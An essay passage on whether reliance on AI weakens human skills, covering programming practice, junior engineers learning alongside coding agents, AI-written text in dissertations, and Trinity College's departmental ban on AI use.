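Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it. Few programmers today could enter a program in binary with switches, and their software is no worse as a result. Codeforces puzzles and logic puzzles have definite answers, so they are the kind of problem AI handles best. A young programmer who gets slower at them may have lost a skill about as useful today as calculating π by hand.

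The learning studies are good evidence that relying on AI can weaken the skill it replaces. But a future expert would mainly need the skills that agents still lack, such as inferring what a maintainer wants and keeping code well organised. The studies don't measure those skills, so they are much weaker evidence that relying on AI weakens the judgement needed to supervise it.

But the two skills may be connected if Nedelcu is right about where engineers get their intuition. Suppose a beginner makes the staff-discount mistake in the online shop and has to find out a year later why the receipts are wrong. She will probably never misread such a list again. If an agent makes the mistake and another agent repairs it, the shop gets correct receipts, but no one learns from the mistake.

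The payroll data give this worry some support. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right, firms increasingly want tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice, mentoring and repeated exposure to real situations. A firm that wants such knowledge but hires fewer beginners is relying on experienced workers without training enough people to replace them.

But beginners may not need to type code to get that exposure. A junior engineer with agents could try five designs for a feature in a week, where her predecessors tried one, and see which broke when the requirements changed. To learn from this, she would have to predict which would break before she looked, and somebody would have to let her deal with the consequences. The three Carnegie Mellon professors who want students to study excellent programs are proposing a similar change, from writing code to judging it. Nobody has yet followed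 people trained this way for long enough to see whether they become as good as those who learned by writing code.

### Dissertations

Graduate students in philosophy learn mostly by writing, so it is hard to separate the skill that AI replaces from the skill they need. When they draft a chapter, they practice the abilities that Hills counts as understanding.

AI may also be displacing part of "the work through which scientific expertise is developed", according to Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, who found AI writing in 29% of American science and engineering dissertations from 2026. They analysed every abstract, then a random sample of complete dissertations to confirm that AI writing in an abstract indicates AI writing in the rest. Weinberg quotes their finding that graduates whose dissertations contain AI writing were less likely to enter academic research than others from the same programme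 and year, and more likely to go into industry or posts without a path to tenure.

That could mean AI left them less well trained, but it could equally mean that students who had already decided to leave academia saw no reason to spend another year improving their writing. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. A student who wrote badly in English but did excellent experiments may also have lost nothing that matters to a scientist.

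At Weinberg's request, the same team checked the abstracts of philosophy dissertations for AI writing. The team found it in 1.3% of those from 2024, 7.8% from 2025 and 11.1% of those analysed so far from 2026, about a quarter of the total expected that year. American universities award only a few hundred philosophy PhDs a year, so the 2026 figure probably represents about a dozen people. An abstract counts if more than 2% of it looks machine-written, so a single sentence could be enough. The list of dissertations is also incomplete, with only one from Stanford's philosophy department in ten years.

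Weinberg worries less about the current numbers than about how administrators will interpret them. A dean might ask why the university pays a student to write for several years when AI could help her finish in months. That is a fair question if the university is paying for dissertations, but if it is paying to train philosophers, a faster dissertation could be worse value, much as a firm that cuts spending on beginners may end up without engineers.

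### Trinity College's ban

In November, the philosophy department at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, voted unanimously to forbid AI in its courses "in any capacity and for any purpose" (Weinberg, 2026, *Philosophy Department Bans AI Use*). The ban covers summarizing the reading, brainstorming, researching for presentations and oral exams, editing, and compiling a bibliography. The department argues that philosophy cultivates the abilities to think, read, write, speak, reason and live ethically, and that AI undermines all of them. Shane Ewegen, a professor there, said the department also wanted to avoid having six contradictory policies. The ban currently applies to the teachers too, none of whom uses AI or wants to.

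The learning experiments support part of this. A student who asks Claude for an objection to Descartes skips the search for one, which is what she came to practise. But the experiments don't support the claim that every use undermines every ability, because the effect depends on whether the help replaces the student's own reasoning. Correcting a foreign student's prepositions replaces little of it. Still, a single rule is easier to understand than a list of exceptions, and students tempted to cheat are poor judges of which uses are harmless.

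One commenter on Weinberg's report objected that the department can't enforce the ban. Others replied that a rule can make the department's expectations clear and change what students think is normal, even if few offenders get caught. The Codeforces results suggest that oral exams could complement the ban. A student who had to defend her essay aloud, as Pegden wants speakers to do with a proof, would soon reveal whether she had done the thinking. The exam would also reward a student who had come to understand her argument better by spending an evening having Claude attack it, although Trinity's policy forbids this.
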